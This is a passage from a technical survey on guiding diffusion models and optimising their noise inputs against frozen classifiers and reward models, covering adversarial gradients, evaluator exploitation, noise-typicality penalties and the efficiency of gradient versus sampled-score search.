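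| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

By Bayes' rule, s = 1 is the correct setting, and with exact gradients it should have brought the generator trained without labels close to the one trained with labels. Instead, guidance at s = 1 made the generator trained without labels worse. The classifier's gradient was probably a poor estimate of the true ∇ log p(y | xₜ), even though its developers had trained it for this purpose.

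It is also unclear what distribution a scale above 1 samples from. Dhariwal and Nichol regard the method as still grounded in a renormalised density proportional to p(y | x)ˢ. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof by Chao and colleagues that a scale other than 1 does not generally correspond to a valid density. One reason for doubt is that the density at each noise level should be the result of adding noise to the density of finished images. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to come from a finished image with class probability 1 or from one with class probability 0. At s = 2, the sharpened density of finished images implies a weight for the noisy image equal to the average of 1² and 0², or 0.5, but guidance uses the square of the average, 0.25. The two weights agree at s = 1, but at other scales the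 finished images need not follow the sharpened density.

### Which image the classifier reads

The formula needs the probability of a label given a noisy image, but ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a small classifier to recognise the attribute "female" in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and added diffusion noise to the validation images. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the 400 noise levels. When they guided a generator with its gradient on noisy images, the sampling chain was pushed so far off course that sampling failed.

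Dhariwal and Nichol trained a new classifier on images with the same noise as the generator's. This takes labelled data and a separate training run, which a developer has to repeat for new labels or a different noise process. Sampling then takes fairly little compute, because the backward pass goes only through the classifier. Some mismatch remains, because the classifier learned from noisy real photographs and the chain's intermediate images may no longer resemble them after many guided steps.

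Training-free guidance applies an off-the-shelf classifier to the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image, x̂₀(xₜ), rather than to the noisy image xₜ, and guides sampling with the gradient of log p(y | x̂₀(xₜ)) with respect to xₜ. It works with almost any differentiable evaluator, including CLIP, face recognisers and segmentation networks. But the denoiser computes x̂₀ from xₜ, so every step requires backpropagating through the denoiser, which greatly increases memory use.

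The MPGD method avoids this computation by differentiating only with respect to x̂₀. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, tried a version of it on a human-movement generator, with a loss based on whether the person reached a target in the last frame. The gradient was zero for every other frame, so guidance adjusted only the last frame and the person did not reach the target accurately. Differentiating through the denoiser instead spreads the correction over the whole movement.

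The clean estimate can also differ from the images the classifier was trained on, because it approximates the average of all the finished images that could have produced xₜ. If half of them show a face turned left and half a face turned right, the classifier receives a blur of both. The exact calculation would average the classifier's probabilities over the possible images, whereas training-free guidance applies the classifier to the average image. Shen and colleagues cite a proof by Lu and colleagues that the second calculation does not approximate the first.

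### Satisfying the classifier without the content

In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments, with the gradient scale s set to 1, the classifier gave the finished samples a probability of about 50% for the intended class, roughly 500 times chance on ImageNet, but the images did not look like that class. Raising the scale brought the probability close to 100% and fixed the images. At s = 10, for example, the samples for the corgi class look like corgis. Dhariwal and Nichol conclude that the scale can increase tenfold without producing adversarial examples.

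A good score from an off-the-shelf classifier is weaker evidence that guidance worked. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet generator towards the class "indigo bird" and tracked the classifier's loss during sampling. The loss became low even in a run where guidance had failed.

This can happen because guidance sums two gradients, one towards probable images and one towards a higher log p(y | xₜ). The second favours any change that raises log p(y | xₜ), whether it adds a faint pattern to the pixels or makes the image look more like a bird. The denoiser can remove such a pattern at later steps if it treats the pattern as noise. Patterns added near the end of the chain are probably the most likely to survive, because fewer steps remain.

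Ho and Salimans (2022) observed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on an image classifier. They asked whether it improves FID and the Inception score simply because it is adversarial against classifiers of the kind those metrics use. The classifier that guides the sampling is not Inception itself, so this would be a black-box attack, made without access to the target network's weights. Such attacks are possible because images that fool one classifier often fool others.

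The Inception score is easier to exploit than FID because it directly rewards confident classification. In the table above, raising the scale from 1 to 10 for the generator trained with labels increases the Inception score by half and doubles FID. Lost variety could explain both changes without any adversarial patterns, and neither metric is enough to distinguish the two explanations. Ruling out adversarial patterns requires human raters or an evaluator that does not share the classifier's weaknesses.

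### An adversarially trained classifier

Kawar and colleagues tried to improve the gradient by using adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered to fool it, paired with their correct labels. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that changing an image to raise such a classifier's score for a class produces features people associate with that class, while using an ordinary classifier produces meaningless changes.

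Existing adversarially trained classifiers could not read noisy images, so the team trained one that could. Each training image went through these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise at a randomly chosen noise level.
2. Attack the noisy image by following the gradient of the classifier's loss for up to seven steps, keeping the total change within a Euclidean length of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
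4. Train the classifier on the attacked image with its true label.

A 128 × 128 image has 49,152 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly alters each by only about 0.002. Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on top of heavy noise can overwhelm the classifier at the start of training. The team trained the classifier for 240,000 iterations on two GPUs, then used it to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's label-trained generator. They ran each classifier at the guidance scale that gave the best results.

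| Guidance, ImageNet 128 × 128 | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The adversarially trained classifier's improvement over the ordinary one is small compared with the effect of guidance. The stronger scale does not fully explain the improvement, because at s = 1 the ordinary classifier has lower precision (0.80) and lower recall (0.53) than the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, the gain nearly disappears. The best FID is 7.58 with the adversarially trained classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance.

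The team also ran a survey, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Inception. People compared 200 pairs of images that shared a class and a random seed, and said which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured images guided by the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favoured those guided by the ordinary one, and the rest indicated no difference. Among people who chose a side, the majority favoured the adversarially trained classifier in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 31.5%. The difference was slight in many pairs, and in a few the ordinary classifier gave better lighting, saturation or focus.

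### Does ordinary training leave the gradient free?

Part of the case for adversarial training relies on a mathematical result that does not apply to guidance. Kawar and colleagues write that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, citing a proof in Srinivas and Fleuret's *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). That proof concerns logits, the raw outputs fᵢ that a classifier converts into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(g(x)), so the probabilities stay the same while the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g.

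Guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient also adds ∇g to their probability-weighted average, because the probabilities sum to 1. The log-probability gradient is a class's logit gradient minus that average, so ∇g cancels. With two classes, probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and logit gradients 3 and 1, the log-probability gradient for the first class is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If g has a gradient of 100, the result is 103 − 102.5, which is still 0.5. Srinivas and Fleuret state that gradients of the loss do not change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that a comparable alteration to VGG19, an image classifier, badly distorts heatmaps of the important pixels when they are computed from the logits but leaves them unchanged when they are computed from the probabilities.

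Kawar and colleagues add that adversarial training would expose such a manipulation, because the attack depends on the gradient. However, their attack uses the gradient of the loss, which g does not change, so the attacked images and the training loss would also stay the same. The manipulation goes unnoticed in both kinds of training, and it is harmless for guidance.

A weaker version of their argument holds. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient with respect to each input value can change by 10. A classifier can therefore give almost perfect probabilities and still have useless gradients. Ordinary training rewards accurate probabilities at the training images but does little to constrain the gradient directly. Adversarial training would penalize a ripple steep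 enough to let the attack fool the classifier.

### Why training-free guidance is more exposed

Shen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why classifiers that learn from noisy images should have better gradients. Suppose a classifier's loss never exceeds C, and average it over Gaussian noise of size σ added to the image. The averaged loss can change by at most

C √(2/π) / σ

per unit change in the image. A function with a limit of this kind is called Lipschitz, and the limit rules out the cliffs that let a tiny perturbation cause a huge change in the output. If C = 10, the limit is about 16 at σ = 0.5 and about 80 at σ = 0.1. An off-the-shelf classifier has no such guarantee. (The paper also bounds how fast the gradient itself can change, by 2C/σ, but the integrals in its proof give 2C/σ².)

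The guarantee weakens as σ shrinks, so it is weakest in the final steps, which determine fine detail. The proof also assumes a bounded loss, but the usual classification loss is unbounded. The most important limit is that the theorem applies to a loss averaged exactly over the noise. A network trained on noisy images only approximates such a function, and as the ripple example shows, functions with similar values can have quite different gradients.

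The experiments started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced a recognisable cockerel and goldfinch, but the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 did not. An adversarially trained classifier gave much more vivid images than the noise-trained one, so training on noise seems to solve only part of the problem.

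Their main remedy averages the gradient over ten copies of the clean estimate, which they shift, resize, recolour or partly cover at random. A pattern that fools the classifier in only one exact position contributes little to this average. Gaussian noise would match the theorem more closely but would need an impractical number of copies. Since the classifier is much smaller than the denoiser, ten copies lengthen each denoising step by only about 6%. With this averaging, the target's colour and shape begin to appear in ResNet-50's gradients.

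They combine it with two other changes. The Polyak step size divides the guidance gradient by its squared length, so steps are shorter where the gradient is steeper. This mainly speeds up convergence. "Time travel", which earlier methods used, adds noise after a guided step to return the image to the previous noise level, then repeats the step. The fresh noise removes some of the errors that guidance introduced, but repeating steps requires more denoiser runs.

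To test text guidance on ImageNet, Shen and colleagues steered the generator with one CLIP model and scored the images with a larger one, so that images adversarial to the first would not automatically score well. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. The two CLIP models are closely related, so this check could miss errors they share. Shen and colleagues left out the averaging on the movement generator, where the loss was a hand-written formula and adversarial gradients were not an obvious problem. They don't claim to remove adversarial gradients entirely, which they say requires training.

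### Steadier gradients from non-robust classifiers

Vaeth and colleagues measured how much a classifier's gradient changes between neighbouring noise levels, relative to the change in the image. They call a classifier robust if it was trained on images with diffusion noise, a weaker condition than adversarial training. On CelebA, giving a non-robust classifier a one-step estimate of the clean image largely restored its accuracy. This also made its gradients steadier, though still less steady than the robust classifier's, which suggests that accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a classifier can guide sampling.

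Their solution is to guide with a moving average v of the gradients, which they update at each step as

v ← 0.99v + 0.01g

The average starts at zero, so the first gradient has only 1% of its normal effect, and a constant gradient would reach 63% after 100 steps. The slow start is deliberate, because the earliest images are almost pure noise and their gradients are unreliable. Averaging also cancels gradient components that change direction between steps.

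On CelebA, this method achieved an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, a better score than guidance with the noise-trained classifier achieved. On a synthetic set of sports balls, where the task was to generate baseballs, the share of samples that the classifier recognised as baseballs rose from 29.6% to 91.1%, and the class-specific FID fell from 155.2 to 18.5.

The accuracy figures can't show whether the samples exploit the guiding classifier, because they come from that same classifier. In a test on larger portraits, it labelled over 99% of the samples female, but the researchers describe the faces that would otherwise have been male as only slightly altered. The class-specific FID improved by 7.5 points, so the images did move somewhat closer to real photographs of women. A moving average would not remove a shortcut that raises the score in the same way at every step.

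### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans removed the outside classifier altogether. They train a single denoiser on labelled images and hide the label at random for some of them, so that it learns to predict noise both with a label, ε_θ(xₜ, c), and without one, ε_θ(xₜ). Sampling uses

ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(xₜ, c) − w ε_θ(xₜ)

If the model predicts 0.4 with the label and 0.5 without it, and w = 2, the formula gives 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The label lowers the prediction by 0.1, and the formula lowers it by a further 0.2.

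The expression for ε̃ also follows from Bayes' rule. A generator that models both p(xₜ | c) and p(xₜ) implicitly defines a classifier, p(c | xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | c)/p(xₜ), and with exact noise predictions the gradient of its log-probability is −[ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]/σₜ. Substituting this gradient into the classifier guidance formula, with ε_θ(xₜ, c) as the starting prediction and s = w, gives ε̃. The difference between a real network's two predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier, so the step is not a gradient-based attack on one.

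By varying w, Ho and Salimans obtained a trade-off between FID and Inception score similar to that of classifier guidance. This partly answers their worry, since it shows that a generator can reach such scores without following any classifier's gradient. Adversarial effects may still have contributed to the gains from classifier guidance.

Classifier-free guidance became the default largely because it is simple. It needs no second network and no backward pass during sampling, although it needs two predictions from the denoiser at each step. Training changes by only one line of code, which sometimes drops the label. The label can also be a text prompt, so the method suits text-to-image models. As with classifier guidance, samples become less varied as the guidance weight w rises.

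Classifier-free guidance works only for conditions the generator learned during training. Kawar and colleagues point out that an outside classifier can add new classes to an already trained generator, or guide it to combine several classes in one image. Guiding samples toward a preference score or a measured property of a molecule usually requires an outside evaluator too.

The implicit classifier can also be used to check an outside one. DocVCE (2025) filters the outside classifier's gradients by their agreement with an implicit classifier, which should reduce the influence of patterns that only the outside classifier responds to. The filter can't catch errors that both classifiers share, and it may discard a correct gradient where the generator models the class poorly.

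## Optimising a single input against a frozen scorer

Reward backpropagation changes a generator's weights, and guidance changes its sampling steps. An optimiser can also apply the reward gradient to a single input and leave every network as it is. It starts from an input x, such as an array of pixels, and repeats

x ← x + η ∇ₓr(x)

where η is the step size. This needs no training run, but it improves only one output, so a user has to repeat the whole optimisation for the next one.

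The optimiser can adjust the noise from which a frozen diffusion model makes an image, rather than the pixels themselves. It can then reach only images that the model can make, and this restriction strongly affects what kind of exploitation appears.

### Raw pixels

When the optimiser works directly on pixels, nothing keeps the result looking like a picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. Some of the images they found look like television static and others like abstract patterns, yet the classifier gave them labels such as "lion" with more than 99% confidence. They found such images with gradient ascent and also with an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the ones that score higher, so the gradient is not essential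 for finding them.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no output for "none of these 1,000 classes". Its probabilities must add up to 1, so a high probability for "lion" means only that the evidence for "lion" outweighs the evidence for the other 999 labels.

Fooling images are a problem for feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a neuron in order to show what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reviews the remedies. Some methods penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each optimisation step, which also helped training-free guidance. The strongest methods restrict the search to images that a learned generator can produce.

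In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) plotted how each pixel in a photograph of a house finch affected a classifier's confidence in "gold finch". The plain gradient was noisy and did not centre on the bird. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the photograph concentrated it on the bird, but adding too much noise to the copies made it too coarse to use.

They also used a diffusion model to maximise the activation of single neurons in an ImageNet classifier, and compared the results with an earlier attack that changes pixels. The pixel attack activated the neurons more strongly but mostly produced artificial patterns. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", the diffusion model added sand to the picture, which showed what the neuron detects.

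### The starting noise of a diffusion model

Let G(z) be the image that a frozen diffusion model and its decoder make from noise z. The optimiser now maximises r(G(z)), and the chain rule gives

∇_z r = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ ∇ₓr

The matrix removes any part of the pixel gradient corresponding to image changes that small changes in the noise cannot produce. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes a 512 × 512 image, with 786,432 colour values, from 16,384 noise values, so small changes to the noise can move the image in at most 16,384 independent directions. That is about 2% of the directions available when optimising the pixels directly.

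Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, introduced this approach for diffusion models under the name DOODL. They wanted to use off-the-shelf classifiers without relying on blurry one-step clean estimates, so DOODL computes every update from a finished image:

1. Draw Gaussian noise and run a 50-step sampler to get an image.
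2. Compute the loss on 16 random crops of the image and average it.
3. Backpropagate through all 50 steps to the starting noise.
4. Limit each entry of the update to between −0.001 and 0.001, add momentum from earlier updates, and apply the result to the noise together with a little fresh randomness.
5. Rescale the noise to its original length, then run the sampler again.

(The printed algorithm leaves out the rescaling, which the text describes.)

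To save memory, DOODL uses a sampler that a program can run backwards exactly. The sampler keeps two latents, x and y, and updates each with the denoiser's output for the other:

x′ = ax + bε_θ(y)
y′ = ay + bε_θ(x′)

Given x′ and y′, the program can compute ε_θ(x′) and solve for y, then compute ε_θ(y) and solve for x. A reversible mixing step keeps the two latents close together. The backward pass can reconstruct every intermediate latent from the last pair, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

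Wallace and colleagues tested DOODL with classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models. It improved per-class FID by 3.2%, 5.3% and 0.4% respectively compared with plain Stable Diffusion, while guidance from one-step estimates worsened FID on all three. DOODL's main drawback is that it is slow. Clark and colleagues point out that the optimisation must start again for every prompt and metric, and Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, measured DOODL at 24 seconds per update and 20 minutes per image.

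Their own method, ReNO, reduces this to between 20 and 50 seconds by using generators distilled to a single denoising step. Backpropagating through only one step also avoids the long product of matrices that can make the gradient explode. ReNO updates the noise 50 times and keeps the highest-scoring image. It maximises a weighted sum of four evaluators' scores, partly because an image that exploits one evaluator may not exploit the others.

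Tests on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, show the effect of each evaluator. A separate question-answering model judged colour accuracy, which is whether objects have the colours specified in the prompt. None of the runs optimised the aesthetic predictor's score.

| Evaluator optimised | Colour accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 5.475 |
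| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.611 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.711 |
| All four | 0.783 | 5.704 |

Optimising for CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, improved colour accuracy but lowered the aesthetic score. Optimising the combination improved both. It also raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks images with an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62, and human raters preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's originals in up to 77% of comparisons. These are real improvements, since neither the object detector nor the raters had any part in the optimisation. Images for the same prompt also became more varied, whereas fine-tuning against an evaluator often makes them nearly identical.

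However, ReNO depends on stopping early. Eyring and colleagues say that finding the best-scoring noise would be undesirable, because it could be an adversarial sample that exploits the evaluators.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, raised the score much further. Their method, DNO, uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and optimises all of that noise along with the starting noise. The deterministic sampler is a special case in which the added noise follows a fixed formula, so the highest score DNO can reach is at least as high. In their experiments, the score also rose faster than with the deterministic sampler.

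On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes per image and to 8.59 in a longer run. Generating images for ten minutes and keeping the best reached 6.53, and fine-tuning with AlignProp for about 12 hours reached 8.94. But DNO's control extends to the last denoising steps, where adversarial patterns are probably most likely to survive.

### Keeping the noise typical of a Gaussian

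Optimising the noise can push a frozen generator's outputs outside the distribution it learned. Tang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then optimised the noise with a reward that peaks at (1.4, 1.4). After 1,000 steps, every point had left the ring. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "black duck", 50 steps of optimising for brightness turned the duck white.

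They attribute this to the optimised noise no longer resembling anything the denoiser received in training. The starting noise consists of 16,384 independent values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its squared length averages 16,384 and its length is almost always within a few units of √16,384 = 128. The density is highest at the all-zero vector, but the region around zero is so small that a random draw practically never lands there. A penalty on low density would pull the noise toward zero, an input on which the denoiser may make large errors.

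ReNO avoids this by using the density of the vector's length, which leads to the term

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where d is the number of entries. K is highest at ‖z‖ = √(d − 1), again about 128. DOODL's rescaling serves the same purpose.

A vector can have the right length and still be nothing like Gaussian noise. If all 16,384 entries equal 1, the length is exactly 128, but the average entry is 1, whereas in a Gaussian draw it would typically be within about 0.01 of zero.

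DNO's penalty tests more than the length. It cuts z into m short vectors zᵢ with k entries each (k = 2 by default) and computes

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖
M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

M₁ is large if the entries have the wrong average. M₂ is large if they have the wrong variance or if the entries within each short vector are correlated. Two standard inequalities then limit the probability that Gaussian noise would produce values this large:

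p₁ = min{2 exp(−mM₁²/(2k)), 1}
p₂ = min{2 exp(−m(max{√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0})²/2), 1}

(The paper prints "max" instead of the outer "min", but that would make both limits at least 1 and therefore useless.) For the vector of ones, M₁ = √2 and p₁ is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. The repeating sequence 1, 1, −1, −1 has the right length and an average of zero, so M₁ does not detect it. But the two entries in each pair are equal, so M₂ = 1 and p₂ is below 10⁻²⁸⁰.

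The full objective is

r(G(z)) + γ E_Π[log p₁ + log p₂]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the average runs over random shuffles Π of the entries. Tang and colleagues shuffle because Gaussian noise is equally likely in any order, and they want to test many possible pairings.

Averaging over shuffles also has a drawback that they do not discuss. A random shuffle breaks up the repeating sequence, so most shuffled copies would pass the test. The average over all shuffles is the same for any two vectors with the same entries in a different order. Sorting a Gaussian draw from lowest to highest would therefore change neither its length nor the averaged penalty, but the denoiser would receive a smooth ramp instead of noise.

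The penalty still helped in practice. Tang and colleagues optimised for brightness with prompts for black animals, and for darkness with prompts for white ones. The penalty slowed the optimisation slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to two evaluators not used in the optimisation. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the penalty kept the HPSv2 and PickScore scores from falling. The benefit was smaller when the reward was an evaluator trained on human judgements than when it was brightness or darkness, which directly contradicted the prompts.

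### How much protection the generator gives

Augustin and colleagues found that the diffusion model is a strong prior for meaningful changes rather than adversarial perturbations. This is plausible because other researchers have used diffusion models to remove adversarial perturbations from images before classifying them, and a generator that tends to remove these perturbations should also rarely produce them.

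Other parts of DiG-IN's method also contributed alongside the prior. DiG-IN averages the loss over 16 random crops with added Gaussian noise and makes only 15 updates. It also optimises the text embeddings that condition each denoising step, with a step size 100 times larger than for the starting noise. Much of the change may therefore come through the text input, where it is more likely to affect what the picture shows.

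Keeping the images realistic did not prevent exploitation either. In one experiment, DiG-IN searched for images that a CLIP-based classifier assigned to a class with high probability and a second classifier with low probability. It produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that CLIP labelled "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs with the same content, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. CLIP also mislabelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. Because these errors occur on ordinary photographs, restricting the search to natural images could not have ruled them out.

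In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that penalties on the noise are fundamentally insufficient. They show that a tiny change to the noise can produce a markedly different image, so keeping the noise close to its starting point does not keep the image close. This is a better argument against limiting how far the noise moves than against DNO's penalty, which allows any movement that keeps the noise looking Gaussian. The image can also change without getting worse.

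The examples are more persuasive. When DNO was run with the aesthetic predictor on the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the result scored highly but did not show a fly. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture of something else can still score highly. With a reward for darkness, DNO produced almost entirely black images that lost the white cat specified in the prompt.

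MIRA adds a penalty that grows as the denoising process departs from the one the original noise would have produced. This penalty approximates the KL divergence between the two distributions of images. On 45 animal prompts, a measure of distance from Stable Diffusion's usual images was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. In a separate comparison, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80.3% of the time, even though MIRA's had lower aesthetic scores.

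With a larger generator, SDXL, and HPSv2 as the optimised scorer, the preference for MIRA shrank to 55.75%. HPSv2 takes the prompt as an input, which may explain part of the difference, but the generator and the prompts also changed. All of these comparisons come from the MIRA paper, so independent tests would be useful.

The experiments suggest that a diffusion model filters out meaningless pixel patterns much better than it filters out recognisable mistakes. An evaluator that ignores the prompt or confuses waffles with waffle irons will still do so when the images look natural.

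### Designs with a measurable value

Exploitation is easier to see in proteins, materials and robot bodies than in images, because a laboratory or simulator can measure the properties of such designs. Only people or other models can judge whether an image deserves its high score. In offline model-based optimisation, researchers start with a fixed set of designs whose values are already measured. They train a model f̂ to predict a design's value, follow its gradient to a new design, and take new measurements only at the end.

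Suppose the true value of a design x is 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when x = 2, and the data contain the designs 0, 1 and 2 with values 0, 3 and 4. The best-fitting straight line is f̂(x) = 2x + 1/3. Gradient ascent from the best known design, with a step size of 0.5, moves x up by 1 each time:

| Design x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 0 |
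| 5 | 10.33 | −5 |

The line fits the data fairly well, and every step makes the design worse.

Conservative Objective Models, or COMs, which Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, change how the predictor learns before anyone freezes it. The training loss is

L(θ) = ½ E_D[(f̂_θ(x) − y)²] + α(E_μ[f̂_θ(x)] − E_D[f̂_θ(x)])

The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the data set D, where y is the measured value. For the second term, the program runs gradient ascent on the current model, starting from designs in D, and collects the designs μ that it reaches. Training then lowers the predictions for μ and raises those for D, and α sets the strength of this adjustment. The method needs no measurements of the new designs because it penalises high predictions for them whatever their true values are.

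In the example, suppose the ascent moves each design up by 1, and let α = 1. The slope that minimises the loss falls from 2 to 0.5, so the line overestimates distant designs by much less. It also fits the data less well, because a straight line cannot become flatter in only one place. A neural network can lower its predictions outside the data while staying fairly accurate within it. If α is too large, however, the optimiser will avoid good new designs along with bad ones.

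Trabucco and colleagues reported that COMs outperformed several earlier methods on tasks from Design-Bench, a set of benchmarks for offline optimisation. The tasks were to design protein sequences, robot bodies, neural-network controller weights and superconducting materials. A simulator can test a new robot body directly, but a new superconductor's "true" value comes from another learned model, so a design could in principle exploit both that model and the frozen predictor. The benchmark's developers also found that plain gradient ascent was competitive with more elaborate methods on most of the tasks. The failure in the example is therefore a risk of following a frozen predictor's gradient, and how soon it appears depends on the data and on how far the optimiser moves.

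## Why gradients reach adversarial inputs sooner than sampled scores

An optimiser can raise a frozen evaluator's score without its gradient, by trying changes and keeping the ones that score well. The evolutionary search for fooling images worked this way. The gradient mainly makes the search faster, and much faster for an image with hundreds of thousands of colour values.

### One step in a linear approximation

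Write the evaluator's score as r(x) = q(x) + e(x), where q is the true objective expressed on the evaluator's scale and e is the evaluator's error. For a small enough change u, both terms are roughly linear, so

r(x + u) − r(x) ≈ gᵀu, where g = ∇q + ∇e

A step of length ρ along g raises the score by ρ‖g‖, the most that any step of that length can gain. A step of the same length in a uniformly random direction is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so its average gain is zero. In d dimensions, the component of this random step along g has a standard deviation of only ρ/√d, so the standard deviation of the gain is ρ‖g‖/√d.

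A 512 × 512 colour image has d = 786,432, and √d is about 887. Trying many random steps and keeping the best one helps little, because the largest of N roughly normal values lies on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For N = 50,000 this limit is 4.65 standard deviations, or about 0.5% of what the gradient step gains. In Stable Diffusion's latent, which has 16,384 values, the share is about 3.6%. An N of 50,000 is realistic, since Clark and colleagues report that DDPO, a sampled-reward method for diffusion models, used 50,000 scores to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

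The same factor of √d appears in the theory of adversarial examples. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be on the order of √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer.

In this approximation, a gradient step gains more score than random search, but the same share of the gain is error. Suppose ∇q has length 1, ∇e has length 3, and they are at right angles. Then ‖g‖ = √10, and a gradient step of length 1 raises the score by 3.16, of which 0.32 is real improvement and 2.85 is error. Random steps selected for a high score have the same 1:9 split on average, because selection favours only their component along g. Random search exploits the evaluator less after one step because it has gained less score, and at an equal score the expected exploitation would be equal.

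### Pooling the scores into a gradient

Keeping only the best step wastes the information in the other 49,999 scores. The optimiser can instead weight every random direction by the score change it produced and average the results:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ (gᵀuᵢ) uᵢ

If the entries of each uᵢ are independent standard normal values, ĝ equals g on average. Its error has an expected squared length of (d + 1)‖g‖²/N, so the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is about

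√(N / (N + d))

With 50,000 scores, a step along ĝ gains 0.24 of what a step along the true gradient would gain for the full image, and 0.87 for the latent. Both are much more than keeping the best step would gain.

Sampling therefore finds the same direction as backpropagation, but the number of scores it needs grows with the dimension d. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gradient takes about 4.3 scores per dimension, or 3.4 million for the image and 70,000 for the latent. Backpropagation computes the exact direction using about as much extra compute as two more scores. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) describes the same scaling for random finite differences, which estimate a gradient from function values alone. The minimum variance of such an estimate is of order d times the squared length of the gradient, so the number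 of queries grows linearly with d.

### Generators vary along fewer directions

These figures assume that the search takes isotropic steps, which vary the image equally in every direction. But a real generator's samples differ in pose, lighting, colour and composition, and hardly at all in most of the 786,432 directions in which an image could change.

Suppose the samples vary equally along only 100 directions. A typical random step then gains about 10% as much as the best step within those directions, and pooling 50,000 scores gives an estimated direction whose cosine with that best step is 0.999. Sampling is then almost as good as the gradient for finding a popular colour scheme, but it provides no information about a pattern that none of the samples contains.

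Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the range between random and adversarial noise by confining the perturbation to a subspace. The bounds move from the random case to the adversarial case as the subspace's dimension grows, and they also cover nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved. For a linear classifier, the best step within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space achieves about √(m/d) of the maximum gain without that restriction. With m = 16,384 and d = 786,432, this is 14%. But a generator's subspace isn't random. It contains the ways real pictures differ, which probably also affect an evaluator most.

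Sampling also needs fewer queries when the gradient is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are important. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) cites methods whose query count depends on the number s of non-zero entries, and on the input dimension d only through a power of log d. Adversarial gradients on images usually aren't sparse in pixels, since Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbation is effective because it changes every pixel at once. They might be sparse in another representation, such as a list of styles.

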